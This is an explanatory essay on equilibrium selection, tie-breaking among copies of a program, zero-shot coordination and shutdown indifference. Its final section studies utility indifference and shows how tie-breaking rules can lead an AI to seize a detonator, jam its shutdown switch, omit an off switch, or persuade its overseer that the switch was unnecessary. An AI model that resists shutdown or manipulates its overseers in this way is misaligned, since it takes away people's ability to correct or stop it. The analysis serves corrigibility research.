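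An FDT agent can treat the two cases differently. The predictor filled box A by modelling the agent's decision procedure, so the agent gets the 10 because its procedure outputs "A". The trait doesn't depend on the procedure, so the agent ignores the 1,000. Comparing leads also works sensibly in the smoking case, where smoking leads by 9.8 and abstaining by 2, but the same method recommends a safe 3 over the 4 in the risky box.

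### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Replacing the predictor with a second agent turns the risky and safe boxes into a game that economists call the stag hunt. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone.

| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ann hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Ann hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Harsanyi and Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), proposed two standards for choosing between such equilibria, and the two standards select different equilibria in this game.

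One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player does better in it. Each hunter gets 4 in the stag equilibrium and 3 in the other, so the stag equilibrium payoff-dominates the other.

Risk dominance concerns what a player loses by deviating alone. If both are hunting stag, a hunter who switches to hare loses 4 − 3 = 1. If both are hunting hare, a hunter who switches to stag loses 3 − 0 = 3. In a game with two players and two actions each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the players' losses is larger. The products are 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant.

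Using a product avoids having to compare Ann's utilities with Ben's. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 10 changes the products to 10 and 90, so hare still has the larger product. In a symmetric game, risk dominance also selects the action that is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either. Such a player values stag at 2 and hare at 3, and would prefer stag only if more than 75% confident that the other hunter will choose it. Each lead is the loss from deviating, so theories that compare leads select the safe box for the same reason.

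The case for risk dominance is that a player controls only its own action. Suppose that anyone who hunts hare also gives the other hunter meat worth 2. Both hunting hare is now worth 5 to each, while both hunting stag is still worth 4, so the hare equilibrium becomes payoff-dominant. But neither hunter can affect the gift it receives. The losses are still 1 and 3, and each hunter has the same reasons as before for choosing one action over the other. Payoff dominance counts the gift much as Demski's rejected rule counts the trait.

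The comparison is not exact, because the two hunters together do control the gifts. If they could rely on each other to reason in the same way, they would have good reason to choose the equilibrium that is better for both. In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to such payoff-dominant equilibria for players of this kind. Harsanyi dropped that priority in his 1995 theory, which relies on risk instead.

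Even when both standards agree, it is hard to explain how the players come to expect the right equilibrium. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, two friends want to meet at a party. Meeting at party A is worth 3 to each, meeting at party B is worth 2, and missing each other is worth 0. Each should go to B only if more than 60% confident that the other will. Even with no other evidence, it would be a mistake to think your friend equally likely to go to either party, because he should then think the same about you and go to A. But he could still go to B, because he may be more than 60% confident that you will go there, think you are equally confident that he will, and so on. Such beliefs are coherent, though it is unclear how a rational person would come to have them.

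Either standard can also produce a tie. If a hare were worth 2 instead of 3, the losses would all be 2 and the products would both be 4, so only payoff dominance would select stag. If Ann and Ben value a meeting at 1 wherever it happens, neither standard selects a place.

### Bargaining, repetition and commitment

Nash's bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950, also uses a product, but it solves a different problem. It applies when players can make a binding agreement and know what each will get if they fail to agree. It selects the feasible agreement that maximises

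(Ann's utility − what she gets without agreement) × (Ben's utility − what he gets without agreement).

Suppose the two hunters will each hunt hare if they can't agree. Agreeing to hunt stag gains each of them 1, so the product of their gains is 1, while agreeing to hunt hare gains them nothing, so the product is 0. The bargaining solution therefore selects stag, although risk dominance selects hare. They differ because a binding contract removes the danger of hunting stag alone, which is the only reason to hunt hare.

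The agreement need not be an equilibrium either. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the lone cooperator gets 0. If players who can't agree both defect, mutual cooperation is the bargaining solution because the product of the players' gains over mutual defection is 2 × 2 = 4, the largest possible. Without a contract, both would still defect.

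Players without contracts can cooperate if they meet repeatedly. Under the grim trigger strategy, a player cooperates until somebody defects, then always defects. Suppose each player values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now. If both use grim trigger, a player who starts defecting gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if γ is at least 1/3.

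But always defecting is also an equilibrium, and there are many others. Folk theorems describe what equilibria can achieve in repeated games, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the players still have to choose one. If they choose only between grim trigger and always defecting, the repeated dilemma is a stag hunt. Measured per round, a player loses 3γ − 1 by switching from grim trigger to always defecting when the other uses grim trigger, and 1 − γ by switching the other way when the other always defects. Grim trigger is therefore risk-dominant only if γ is above 1/2. If γ is between 1/3 and 1/2, cooperation is stable but riskier to attempt than defection.

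A single agent could escape a bad equilibrium by following the best plan, but when there are two agents, the best plan for each depends on the other's. The essay *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* suggests that when all players have the same utility function, each can follow the simplest equilibrium that maximises that function, without proving anything about the others' code. This works if the others can identify that equilibrium and have no reason to avoid it. A commenter objects that if the others have already settled on a different answer, a player who departs from it alone does harm. The essay's author agrees that players are at most justified in assuming that the others will follow the rule.

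When interests conflict, planning ahead can make things worse. In the game of chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, the one who swerves gets −1, and both get −10 if they crash. A driver who has irrevocably planned to go straight will beat one who responds to other people's plans. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* considers two such planners playing each other. Each has a motive to fix its policy before the other does, even if that means deciding with less information, and both may end up committed to a crash. The essay argues that agents generally need to learn which equilibrium they are in from real or imagined rounds of play, but an updateless agent makes its plan before it has learned this.

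### Reflective oracles

If the agents are programs, it also isn't obvious that they can predict each other at all. If each runs the other's code to find out what it will do, neither ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this problem with an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device.

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" For every such question, it must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and it may choose at random.

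Allowing the oracle to answer at random prevents contradictions. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and the answer would be false. If the oracle answered yes 60% of the time, the program would output 1 only 40% of the time, and the oracle would have to answer no every time. The oracle's answers are consistent only if it says yes exactly half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, which is the only case in which the oracle may answer at random.

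An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, can use the oracle to follow CDT:

1. It scales its utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and writes a program for each action that simulates what would happen if it took that action.
2. It builds a test program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the utilities of the two simulated outcomes. On average this is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility.
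3. It asks the oracle whether the test program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if the answer is no.

If one action is better, the oracle's answer is certain and the agent takes that action. If the actions tie, the test program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle may answer at random. The agent acts on whatever answer it gets, so the oracle also serves as its tie-breaking rule. An agent with more than two actions compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on.

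The simulations can contain other agents that consult the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium. To prove that a reflective oracle exists, they use a version of the fixed-point theorem that Halpern used for ratifiable mixtures. They also note that the oracle's consistency conditions resemble ratifiability.

A version of matching pennies shows where the probabilities come from. Ann and Ben each choose heads or tails. Ann wins 2 if both choose heads and 1 if both choose tails, and Ben wins 1 if their choices differ. A player who doesn't win gets nothing. If Ben chooses heads with probability q, Ann's expected winnings are 2q from heads and 1 − q from tails.

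Suppose q were 0.4. Heads would be worth 0.8 to Ann and tails 0.6, so the oracle would have to make her choose heads every time. Tails would then be better for Ben, so the oracle would have to make him choose tails every time, which contradicts q = 0.4. If q were 0.2, Ann would always choose tails and Ben would always choose heads, again a contradiction. Ann's options must tie, so 2q = 1 − q and q = 1/3. Ben's options must tie too, which requires Ann to choose heads with probability 1/2.

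Ben is indifferent, but the odds he must use depend on Ann's payoffs. If he broke his tie with a fair coin, heads would be worth 1 to Ann and tails 0.5, so she would always choose heads, and Ben would no longer have a tie to break. The players in a mixed equilibrium have no source of exactly the right odds. The oracle provides one, because any other odds would make some of its answers false.

But consistency doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that produces it. In the stag hunt, both hunters go after the stag under one oracle and after hares under another. Under a third, each goes after the stag with probability 3/4, which makes both actions worth 3. When Ann asks which action is better, she receives a correct answer in every case, because the answer depends on Ben's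 behaviour, which depends on the same oracle. Likewise, if the predictor with the two boxes consults the oracle about the agent, the agent takes A and receives 10 under one oracle, and takes B and receives 4 under another.

In the discussion of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, one participant suggests "cooperative oracles", which would select an equilibrium close to one that no other equilibrium could improve on for every player. The hunters would then go after the stag, but players in a one-off prisoner's dilemma would still defect, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The essay's author had been excited by reflective oracles but lost interest on realising that the oracle would need a "will of its own" that pulled the players towards better outcomes to improve on this. The choice of oracle would then determine which equilibrium is selected, which a theory of equilibrium selection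 was supposed to do.

### Agents that have to learn

Fallenstein and colleagues study games that the players already understand. Later researchers have used reflective oracles for players who have to learn what the others will do. A Bayesian player can learn this only if it initially gives the others' actual strategies positive probability. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer identified this requirement in 1993 and called it a grain of truth. It is hard to meet because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, and the others' beliefs have to include that strategy.

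*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies the set of all strategies that a program with access to a reflective oracle can carry out. The set contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the set. The paper proves that in a known game that repeats forever, Bayesian players with such beliefs come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. If the players don't know the game, they can instead repeatedly draw a hypothesis at random, in proportion to their credence in it, and act as if it were true. The probability that a player's strategy is nearly a best response then approaches 1.

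Wyeth and colleagues also show that an ordinary program can compute a series of approximations that converge on a reflective oracle, although the program can never determine how close the latest one is. Their oracle may randomise only when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the question, as in the original definition.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies the same idea to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. Self-AIXI, an earlier design for such an agent, learns a model of its own behaviour, but its guarantees hold only if its actual policy is among the hypotheses it considers. The paper shows that reflective oracles ensure this, as does a new variant called a reflective universal inductor.

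These results explain how players can reach an equilibrium, but not which one they will reach. All the players consult the same oracle, so the choice of oracle partly determines what they do. Their starting beliefs also matter. Wyeth and colleagues discuss a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every available strategy is to cooperate until a certain round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. A player who thinks the other will very probably start defecting in round 20 does best to start in round 19. If both players expect the other to cooperate forever, neither has a reason to defect.

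## How should copies of one program break ties?

Copies of one program share code and starting beliefs, so each can work out what the others will conclude. Unlike players who start with different beliefs, they don't have to learn about each other. But sharing code and beliefs can also make all the copies break a tie the same way when they need to break it differently.

### Wei Dai's two copies

In 2010 Wei Dai described a case that led him to revise UDT. An agent learns that someone has just copied it and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating. Each receives $10 if their letters differ and nothing if they match.

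A UDT1.0 agent judges only its own action, so copy 1 needs to know what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both letters are worth 0. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then by symmetry both letters are worth 10. If copy 1 instead treats copy 2's letter as a fair coin toss, both letters are worth 5. A and B tie under all three assumptions, so the program needs a tie-breaking rule.

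Under an alphabetical rule, both copies choose A and receive nothing. If each tosses its own fair coin, they choose different letters half the time and average $5. A biased coin is no better, because copies that choose A with probability p average $20p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2.

A rule that uses the copies' numbers can do better. If copy 1 takes the first of any tied letters and copy 2 takes the last, they always receive $10. But with this rule they would get nothing in a game that paid them for choosing the same letter. A and B tie in that game too, so a copy that looks only at the values of its own actions cannot tell which rule it needs.

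### What version 1.1 changed

A UDT1.1 agent sets its input aside and first compares all four policies.

| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 |
| AB | A | B | $10 |
| BA | B | A | $10 |
| BB | B | B | $0 |

AB and BA tie, but this tie is harmless if both copies break it in the same way. For example, both can choose the tied policy that comes first alphabetically, which is AB. Each copy then looks up its number, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

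Comparing policies doesn't help the copies unless they use a common order to choose between them. If copy 1 selects AB and copy 2 selects BA, both choose A. If each selects one of the two policies at random, they average $5, the same as if each had tossed a coin to choose between A and B.

The order also must not depend on a copy's own number. If both copies follow the rule "Take the best policy that gives me A", copy 1 chooses AB and copy 2 chooses BA. The copies must agree on the values of the policies as well. If each estimates those values by running simulations with its own random numbers, one may score AB slightly higher and the other BA. Neither then finds a tie, so neither uses the common order. Using the same random numbers in both sets of simulations would prevent this.

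The advantage of a common order grows with the number of copies. Suppose exactly one of ten numbered copies should carry out a task. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, and ten of them tie for best. With a common order, exactly one copy always acts. If the copies randomise separately, they do best when each acts with probability 1/10, but then exactly one acts only 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of the time.

A programmer who gives the copies beliefs about each other instead of an order still in effect chooses between AB and BA. If copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A, neither faces a tie, and both beliefs turn out to be true. But the opposite pair of beliefs would be just as accurate, and nothing in the problem favours either pair.

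Dai offered his revision for agents with the same code and the same preferences. Reasoning about logical correlations (what one program's output implies about another's) had failed even for two such agents, so he doubted that it would always produce a good and fair outcome among agents that differ in both code and preferences.

### FDT with actions and with policies

The formula for FDT in Yudkowsky and Soares selects an action for one set of observations, as UDT1.0 does. An online essay, *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, shows a problem with this approach. In its example, someone copies an agent, tells one copy that it is the guard and the other that it is the inmate, and makes them play a prisoner's dilemma. The inmate's payoff is listed first.

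| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

The guard asks what would follow if the decision procedure gave a different output for the input "guard". Its output for "inmate" would stay the same, so the guard treats the inmate's action as fixed and defects. The inmate reasons the same way, and they end up with 0 and −1 instead of 4 and 3. One could object that both outputs depend on some deeper computation that the copies share, but according to the essay, the formula changes the output directly and leaves that computation alone.

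Comparing policies solves this problem. For an agent equally likely to get either role, always cooperating averages 3.5, always defecting averages −0.5, and each policy that cooperates in only one role averages 0.5. Always cooperating is best, so the copies need no tie-breaker. In Dai's case, however, AB and BA tie under a version of FDT that compares policies, just as they do under UDT1.1, so the copies need the same common order to break the tie.

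Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer the version with policies. A reader of the essay pointed this out, and the essay's author accepted the correction. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also presents FDT as choosing the best decision rule rather than the best action.

### Copies without numbers

If the copies have no numbers, they receive the same input, so every policy gives them the same output. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* shows why this matters with two penny games. In the first, an agent and its exact copy win if they choose the same side of a penny. Both choose heads because it comes first alphabetically, and they win. In the second, they win only if they choose different sides, so the same reasoning makes them lose. But the second game is the first with the names of one player's sides swapped.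 Agents that reason from the fact that they are copies must therefore treat options differently according to their names.

Computer scientists who study networks of identical machines would see the games as different kinds of problem, because making identical machines agree is easier than making them differ. The copies can almost always succeed in the second game if they have private coins and can exchange messages. Each copy tosses n coins and sends the results to the other. If the two sequences differ, the copy whose sequence comes first in a fixed order takes heads and the other takes tails. If the sequences match, each copy tosses one more coin to choose a side. This method fails with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 1 in 2,048 for ten tosses. Without private coins, exchanging messages doesn't help, because both copies would send the same one.

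Schwarz discusses a game in which two players each choose option 1 or option 2. If both choose option 1 they get 0, if both choose option 2 they get 1 each, and if they choose differently they get 2 each. Perfect duplicates in a deterministic world will inevitably match, so option 2 seems better. Schwarz would like to reach that conclusion within CDT but isn't sure how. CDT ranks the options equally if a player's credence that the other will choose option 1 is 1/3. Duplicates that broke this tie by choosing the lower-numbered option would get 0. If they have private coins, they can each choose option 1 with probability 1/3 and average 4/3 each. If the players themselves have different numbers and share an order over policies, they can get 2 each.

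The table below gives the best average payment in two games. One pays each player $10 if their letters match, and the other pays each player $10 if they differ.

| What the players have | Paid for matching | Paid for differing |
|---|---|---|
| Same code, same input | $10 | $0 |
| Same code, same input, one coin that both see | $10 | $0 |
| Same code, same input, private coins | $10 | $5 |
| Same code, different numbers | $10 | $10 |
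| No common code, names or rules | $5 | $5 |

A coin that both players see doesn't help identical copies choose differently, because they react to it identically. But it can help numbered copies share the benefits fairly. If the copy that chooses A gets $12 and the other gets $8, a rule that copy 1 always chooses A and copy 2 always chooses B favours copy 1. If the copies instead use the coin to decide which of them chooses A, they still always choose differently, and each averages $10.

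### Matching what one would have done

An agent can have a coordination problem with itself even if nobody has copied it. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy included an example called Self-Coordination in work she presented in 2025. A predictor tosses a fair coin and shows the agent the result. The agent then presses button A, B or C. Button C always pays $3. A and B pay $4 if the predictor expects the agent would have pressed the same button after the other result, and nothing otherwise.

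Always pressing A and always pressing B are each worth $4, and always pressing C is worth $3. Pressing A after one result and C after the other averages $1.50, because A then pays nothing. An FDT or UDT1.1 agent therefore finds a tie between always pressing A and always pressing B, and it gets $4 if it breaks the tie with a fixed order.

Followers of CDT and EDT may press C. Suppose that such an agent starts by treating all nine policies as equally likely, and that the coin lands heads. Its credence that it would have pressed A after tails is 1/3, so under CDT pressing A is worth 1/3 × $4, or about $1.33. EDT gives A the same value, because only one of the three policies that press A after heads also presses A after tails, so the credence is still 1/3 given that the agent presses A. B has the same value as A, and C is worth $3.

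An agent may still press C even if it is certain that it wouldn't have pressed C after the other result. If it thinks it would have pressed A or B with equal probability, it values each at $2 and presses C. A is better than C only when the agent is more than 75% confident that it would have pressed A after the other result. Kosoy points out that accurate self-knowledge doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid C. An agent that always presses C can correctly predict that it would have pressed C, which makes A and B worthless.

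A policy-comparing agent also needs a reliable order. If it made a new choice between "always A" and "always B" after seeing each result, it would match itself only half the time and average $2. An agent that expects to do this should plan to press C.

### Disambiguative decision theory

Kosoy compares the standard theories with her own, disambiguative decision theory. It comes from her work on infra-Bayesianism, an approach to learning in which an agent holds a set of hypotheses without settling on one probability for each, and prepares for the worst of them. Here the set contains one world for each policy that the agent might have, including whatever a predictor would do in response to that policy. To evaluate a policy π, the agent goes through these worlds, ignores every outcome in which it would have acted contrary to π, and finds the largest expected loss that remains:

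D(π) = max over π′ of Σ P(outcome given π′) × loss(outcome), summed over outcomes consistent with π.

It then selects the policy with the lowest D. The name refers to how considering a policy makes an ambiguous belief more definite.

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, let the loss be the agent's shortfall from $1,001,000, in thousands of dollars. For the policy of taking one box, the two-boxer's world is excluded because the agent always takes both boxes there. Only the one-boxer's world remains, with a loss of 1. Taking both boxes has a score of 1,000, so the agent takes one box.

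Kosoy's theory ties one-boxing and two-boxing in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box only if it expects that the agent, on seeing it full, would take that box alone. Under either policy, an agent that sees the large box empty takes both boxes. A two-boxer always finds it empty, and a one-boxer in that world would act the same way. That world therefore counts against both policies, and each scores 1,000. FDT strictly prefers the one-boxing policy, which yields $1,000,000 rather than $1,000. A follower of Kosoy's theory that breaks the tie alphabetically chooses "both" over "one" and gets $999,000 less.

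If the predictor has a small chance of error, repeating the problem breaks the tie. Suppose the predictor mistakenly fills the large box for a two-boxer 1% of the time. In a single round, both policies have an average loss of 990. Over two rounds, an agent in the two-boxer's world behaves like a one-boxer only if it finds the large box empty both times, which has probability 0.99² = 0.9801. The average loss per round is about 980 for one-boxing and still 990 for two-boxing. Over 100 rounds, it is about 366 for one-boxing and 990 for two-boxing.

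This assumption resembles the trembling hand in game theory. Kosoy defends it by arguing that a real agent is never completely certain which decision problem it faces. She proves that, in a broad class of problems, her theory agrees with FDT after enough repetitions. The class excludes cases like the transparent boxes without noise, where an agent with a worse policy may encounter only situations in which the best policy would have acted the same way.

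Self-Coordination belongs to the class, but the agent can still go wrong in a single round. Let the loss be the shortfall from $4. Always pressing A then has a score of 2, because in the world where the agent presses A after heads and B after tails, heads comes up half the time and pressing A loses 4. Always pressing C has a score of 1, so the agent presses C. Adding 3 to every loss raises the scores to 3.5 for A and 4 for C, and the agent now prefers always pressing A. Adding a constant would not affect an expected utility maximiser, and Kosoy acknowledges that this dependence is odd. She also describes an idealised version without it, but thinks that version is incompatible with learning.

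She accepts these drawbacks because FDT still lacks a method for computing its scores, whereas her theory requires only a set of hypotheses that an agent could learn. Her theory doesn't choose between "always A" and "always B", which have the same score by symmetry, so agents that follow it also need an ordering to break the tie.

### Why ratifiability doesn't help

Ratifiability cannot supply the order that the copies need. In Dai's case, if copy 1 knows the policy is AB, it expects copy 2 to choose B, so choosing A is worth $10 and choosing B is worth nothing. AB is therefore ratifiable, and by the same reasoning so is BA. AA and BB are not ratifiable, but the agent has already rejected them as worse. Tossing private fair coins is also ratifiable, although it averages only $5.

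Ratifiability can never break a tie between two best policies in a game where the copies have the same preferences, each copy has its own input, and the payoffs depend only on what the copies do. In these games, as with the absent-minded driver, a best policy is always ratifiable, because a change that helped one copy would help them all.

The payoffs in Self-Coordination also depend on a prediction, but the conclusion is the same. An agent that knows it would press A after the other result prefers A, and the same holds for B and C. Ratifiability therefore allows all three constant policies, including the one that pays $3.

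### Other-play and the lever game

Programs built by different people don't share an order unless somebody arranges it. Zero-shot coordination is the task of working with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, each player gets 1 for any of the first nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

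Two copies of a program that see the same numbers on the levers should pull the first lever that pays 1. Strangers with no common names for the levers can't do this. If each picks at random from the nine levers that pay 1, they match with probability 1/9 and average about 0.11. Only one lever pays 0.9, so both can identify it without names and get 0.9 every time by pulling it.

The usual training method, self-play, misses this solution. A program that practises with itself settles on one of the nine better levers and always gets 1, then fails with a partner that has settled on another. In other-play, the program practises with a version of itself whose options have been relabelled at random, in any way that leaves the game unchanged. A program that pulls the lower-paying lever with probability x then averages

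0.9x² + (1 − x)²/9,

however it divides the remaining probability among the other nine. This is 1/9 at x = 0 and 0.9 at x = 1, which is the maximum.

The solution depends on the partner's reasoning in the same way. A player who thinks the stranger is equally likely to pull any of the ten levers expects 0.1 from a lever that pays 1 and 0.09 from the lower-paying lever. That lever is better for someone who expects the stranger to use other-play too.

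Hu and colleagues also tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Programs trained by self-play averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners but 2.52 with separately trained ones. Other-play, which shuffled the names of the card colours, raised the average with separately trained partners to 15.32, and to 22.07 when combined with an extra training task. In a trial with 20 members of a board game club, people averaged 15.75 with an other-play program and 9.15 with a self-play program.

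*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) builds the same idea into the program itself by allowing only policies that treat interchangeable options alike. The best such policy in the lever game is again to pull the lever with the 0.9 reward.

### When other-play leaves a tie

Hu and colleagues argued that other-play was the best method for strangers to adopt together, but they assumed that only one kind of policy would have the highest score. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found a game where that assumption fails. Two players each pull one of two identical levers, see what the other did, and pull again. They get 1 in each round if they match and −1 if they don't.

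The first round is a guess, worth 0 on average. If the players match, they can tell the lever they both pulled from the other one, so they can coordinate by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they guess again. Either policy averages 0 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5, and both are optimal under other-play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail in the second round after matching in the first, and their average is −0.5. If programs learned each policy half the time, they would average 0 with each other.

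To remedy this, Treutlein and colleagues added a tie-breaking function, which scores each policy so that every player can select the one with the highest score. The function first replaces the levers' names in the record of each game, numbering the levers from 0 in the order they were first pulled, so repeating becomes "0, 0" and switching becomes "0, 1". A neural network with fixed random settings then scores each record, and the function averages these scores over the games that the policy produces. The scores are arbitrary, but they are the same for everyone who uses the same random seed, the number that determines the network's settings. Treutlein and colleagues prove that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking function is optimal for players who can agree on a method but have no common labels.

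In practice, a player has to train several candidate policies, because the function can only select from policies the player has found. Suppose each training run is equally likely to produce repeating or switching. With one candidate each, two players average 0. With four each, each player has a 1/16 chance of missing the preferred policy, and the average rises to about 0.38. With eight, it is about 0.49. Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 policies and tested groups of up to 32 candidates with 20 different random seeds. Other-play alone produced incompatible players, while other-play with tie-breaking came close to the optimum of 0.5.

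Despite these results, Treutlein and colleagues consider their solution unsatisfactory because it relies on a shared random seed. Such a seed is an arbitrary convention, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to show how strangers can cooperate without one. They suggest that designers should be free to share general ideas but not code, parameters or seeds, though they admit the boundary is vague. A preference for simple policies might qualify as a general idea and would favour repeating. In another of their games, other-play requires one particular player to switch levers after a failure, and the choice of player seems arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to guess again, but no tie-breaker can select that policy because it isn't optimal under other-play.

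Later work moved from programs trained on one game to language models that read a description of it. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that alphabetical order often fails as a common rule, partly because translation can reverse it. "Cat" comes before "dog", but in German "Hund" comes before "Katze". Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy didn't help either. In a game where one player can signal which animal it has seen or pay to reveal it, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the safe option of revealing the animal about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when told that it was playing with another instance of itself. Otherwise it turned on a signal light whichever animal it had seen, which gave its partner no information.

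## How do ties affect agents designed to be indifferent to shutdown?

An agent with almost any goal will achieve less of that goal if someone shuts it down, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown. One way to remove this reason is to make shutdown exactly as valuable to the agent as continuing to run.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, watching an AI whose goals nobody fully understands. An AI that would lose by being blown up has a reason to seize the detonator first. Armstrong makes the explosion depend on a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement. X = 1 sets off the explosives and X = 0 doesn't. Among worlds with the same history up to X, let U(E₁) be the AI's expected utility if X = 1 and U(E₀) its expected utility if X = 0. In every world where X = 1, Armstrong replaces the original utility u with

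v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

If surviving is worth 100 and exploding is worth 0, the adjusted value of exploding is 0 − 0 + 100 = 100. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before X happens don't depend on the probability that X = 1.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a shutdown button. The agent takes an action a, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. One utility function, N, measures success at normal work, and another, S, rewards shutting down. Without a press, the agent receives N. After a press, it receives S + f(a), where

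f(a) = E[N given no press; a] − E[S given a press; a].

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without the press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The expected utility of a is therefore E[N given no press; a], however likely a press is.

Suppose a warehouse robot's work is worth 10 and shutting down on command is worth 1. If the robot leaves its switch alone, the operators will press it with probability 0.5. If it jams the switch, the probability of a successful press falls to 0.1. Without the correction, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 and jamming it is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1. The correction adds f = 10 − 1 = 9 to the value of shutting down, so the robot gets 10 whether or not it is shut down, and both actions are worth 10.

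Designers can't safely replace f with a rough guess. Soares and colleagues prove that if the reward for shutdown is too low, the agent will accept a loss to keep the shutdown button from being pressed. If the reward is too high, the agent will accept a loss to get the button pressed, and might even deliberately cause harm so that its programmers press it.

### What the robot does at the tie

The corrected robot won't give up even a little utility to influence the switch. But if jamming the switch loses no utility, jamming it ties with leaving it alone, and the robot's choice depends on the tie-breaking rule. Armstrong relies on interference having a slight disadvantage. He expects an AI that turns against people to leave the explosives alone, because a plan that doesn't involve seizing them is simpler and less likely to fail.

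If the robot defaults to inaction when its options tie, it leaves the switch alone. But this rule fails when safety requires the robot to act. Suppose it is building a second machine and could add an off switch without losing any utility. Adding the switch and omitting it tie, so the robot omits it. Designers also have to define inaction for a machine that is already moving. For example, a robot rolling towards the switch's cable will cut it unless it brakes.

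Breaking the tie at random is worse, because the risk accumulates. A robot that passes its shutdown switch ten times, and jams it with probability 1/2 each time, has a 1/1,024 chance of leaving it working. Even if the robot jams it with probability only 1% each time, the chance that the switch still works after 100 passes is about 37%.

Breaking ties the way the overseer prefers gives the right result in both cases, much as a follower in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium breaks ties in the leader's favour. The robot needs to know what the overseer wants, and it should use the preferences the overseer had before the robot acted. If it instead ranked tied actions by how satisfied the overseer would end up, it could jam the switch and persuade the overseer that the switch was unnecessary.

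Suppose that jamming the switch frees a piece of wire, which raises the value of the robot's normal work from 10 to 10.01. The correction rises too, so jamming is worth 10.01 whether or not a press follows, while leaving the switch alone is worth 10. As in the sweetening test, the bonus removes the tie, so the robot jams the switch even if its tie-breaking rule is to defer to an overseer who forbids jamming.

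| Tie-breaking rule | Jamming is free | Adding an off switch to a new machine is free | Jamming gains 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Leaves the switch alone | Omits it | Jams the switch |
| Random choice | Jams it half the time | Omits it half the time | Jams the switch |
| Deference | Leaves the switch alone | Adds it | Jams the switch |

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a similar case, in which a system gains slightly by reusing the physical or computational resources of its shutdown button. A naive form of indifference, which rewards the system with whatever it expected on reaching the button, doesn't stop it from avoiding the button altogether.

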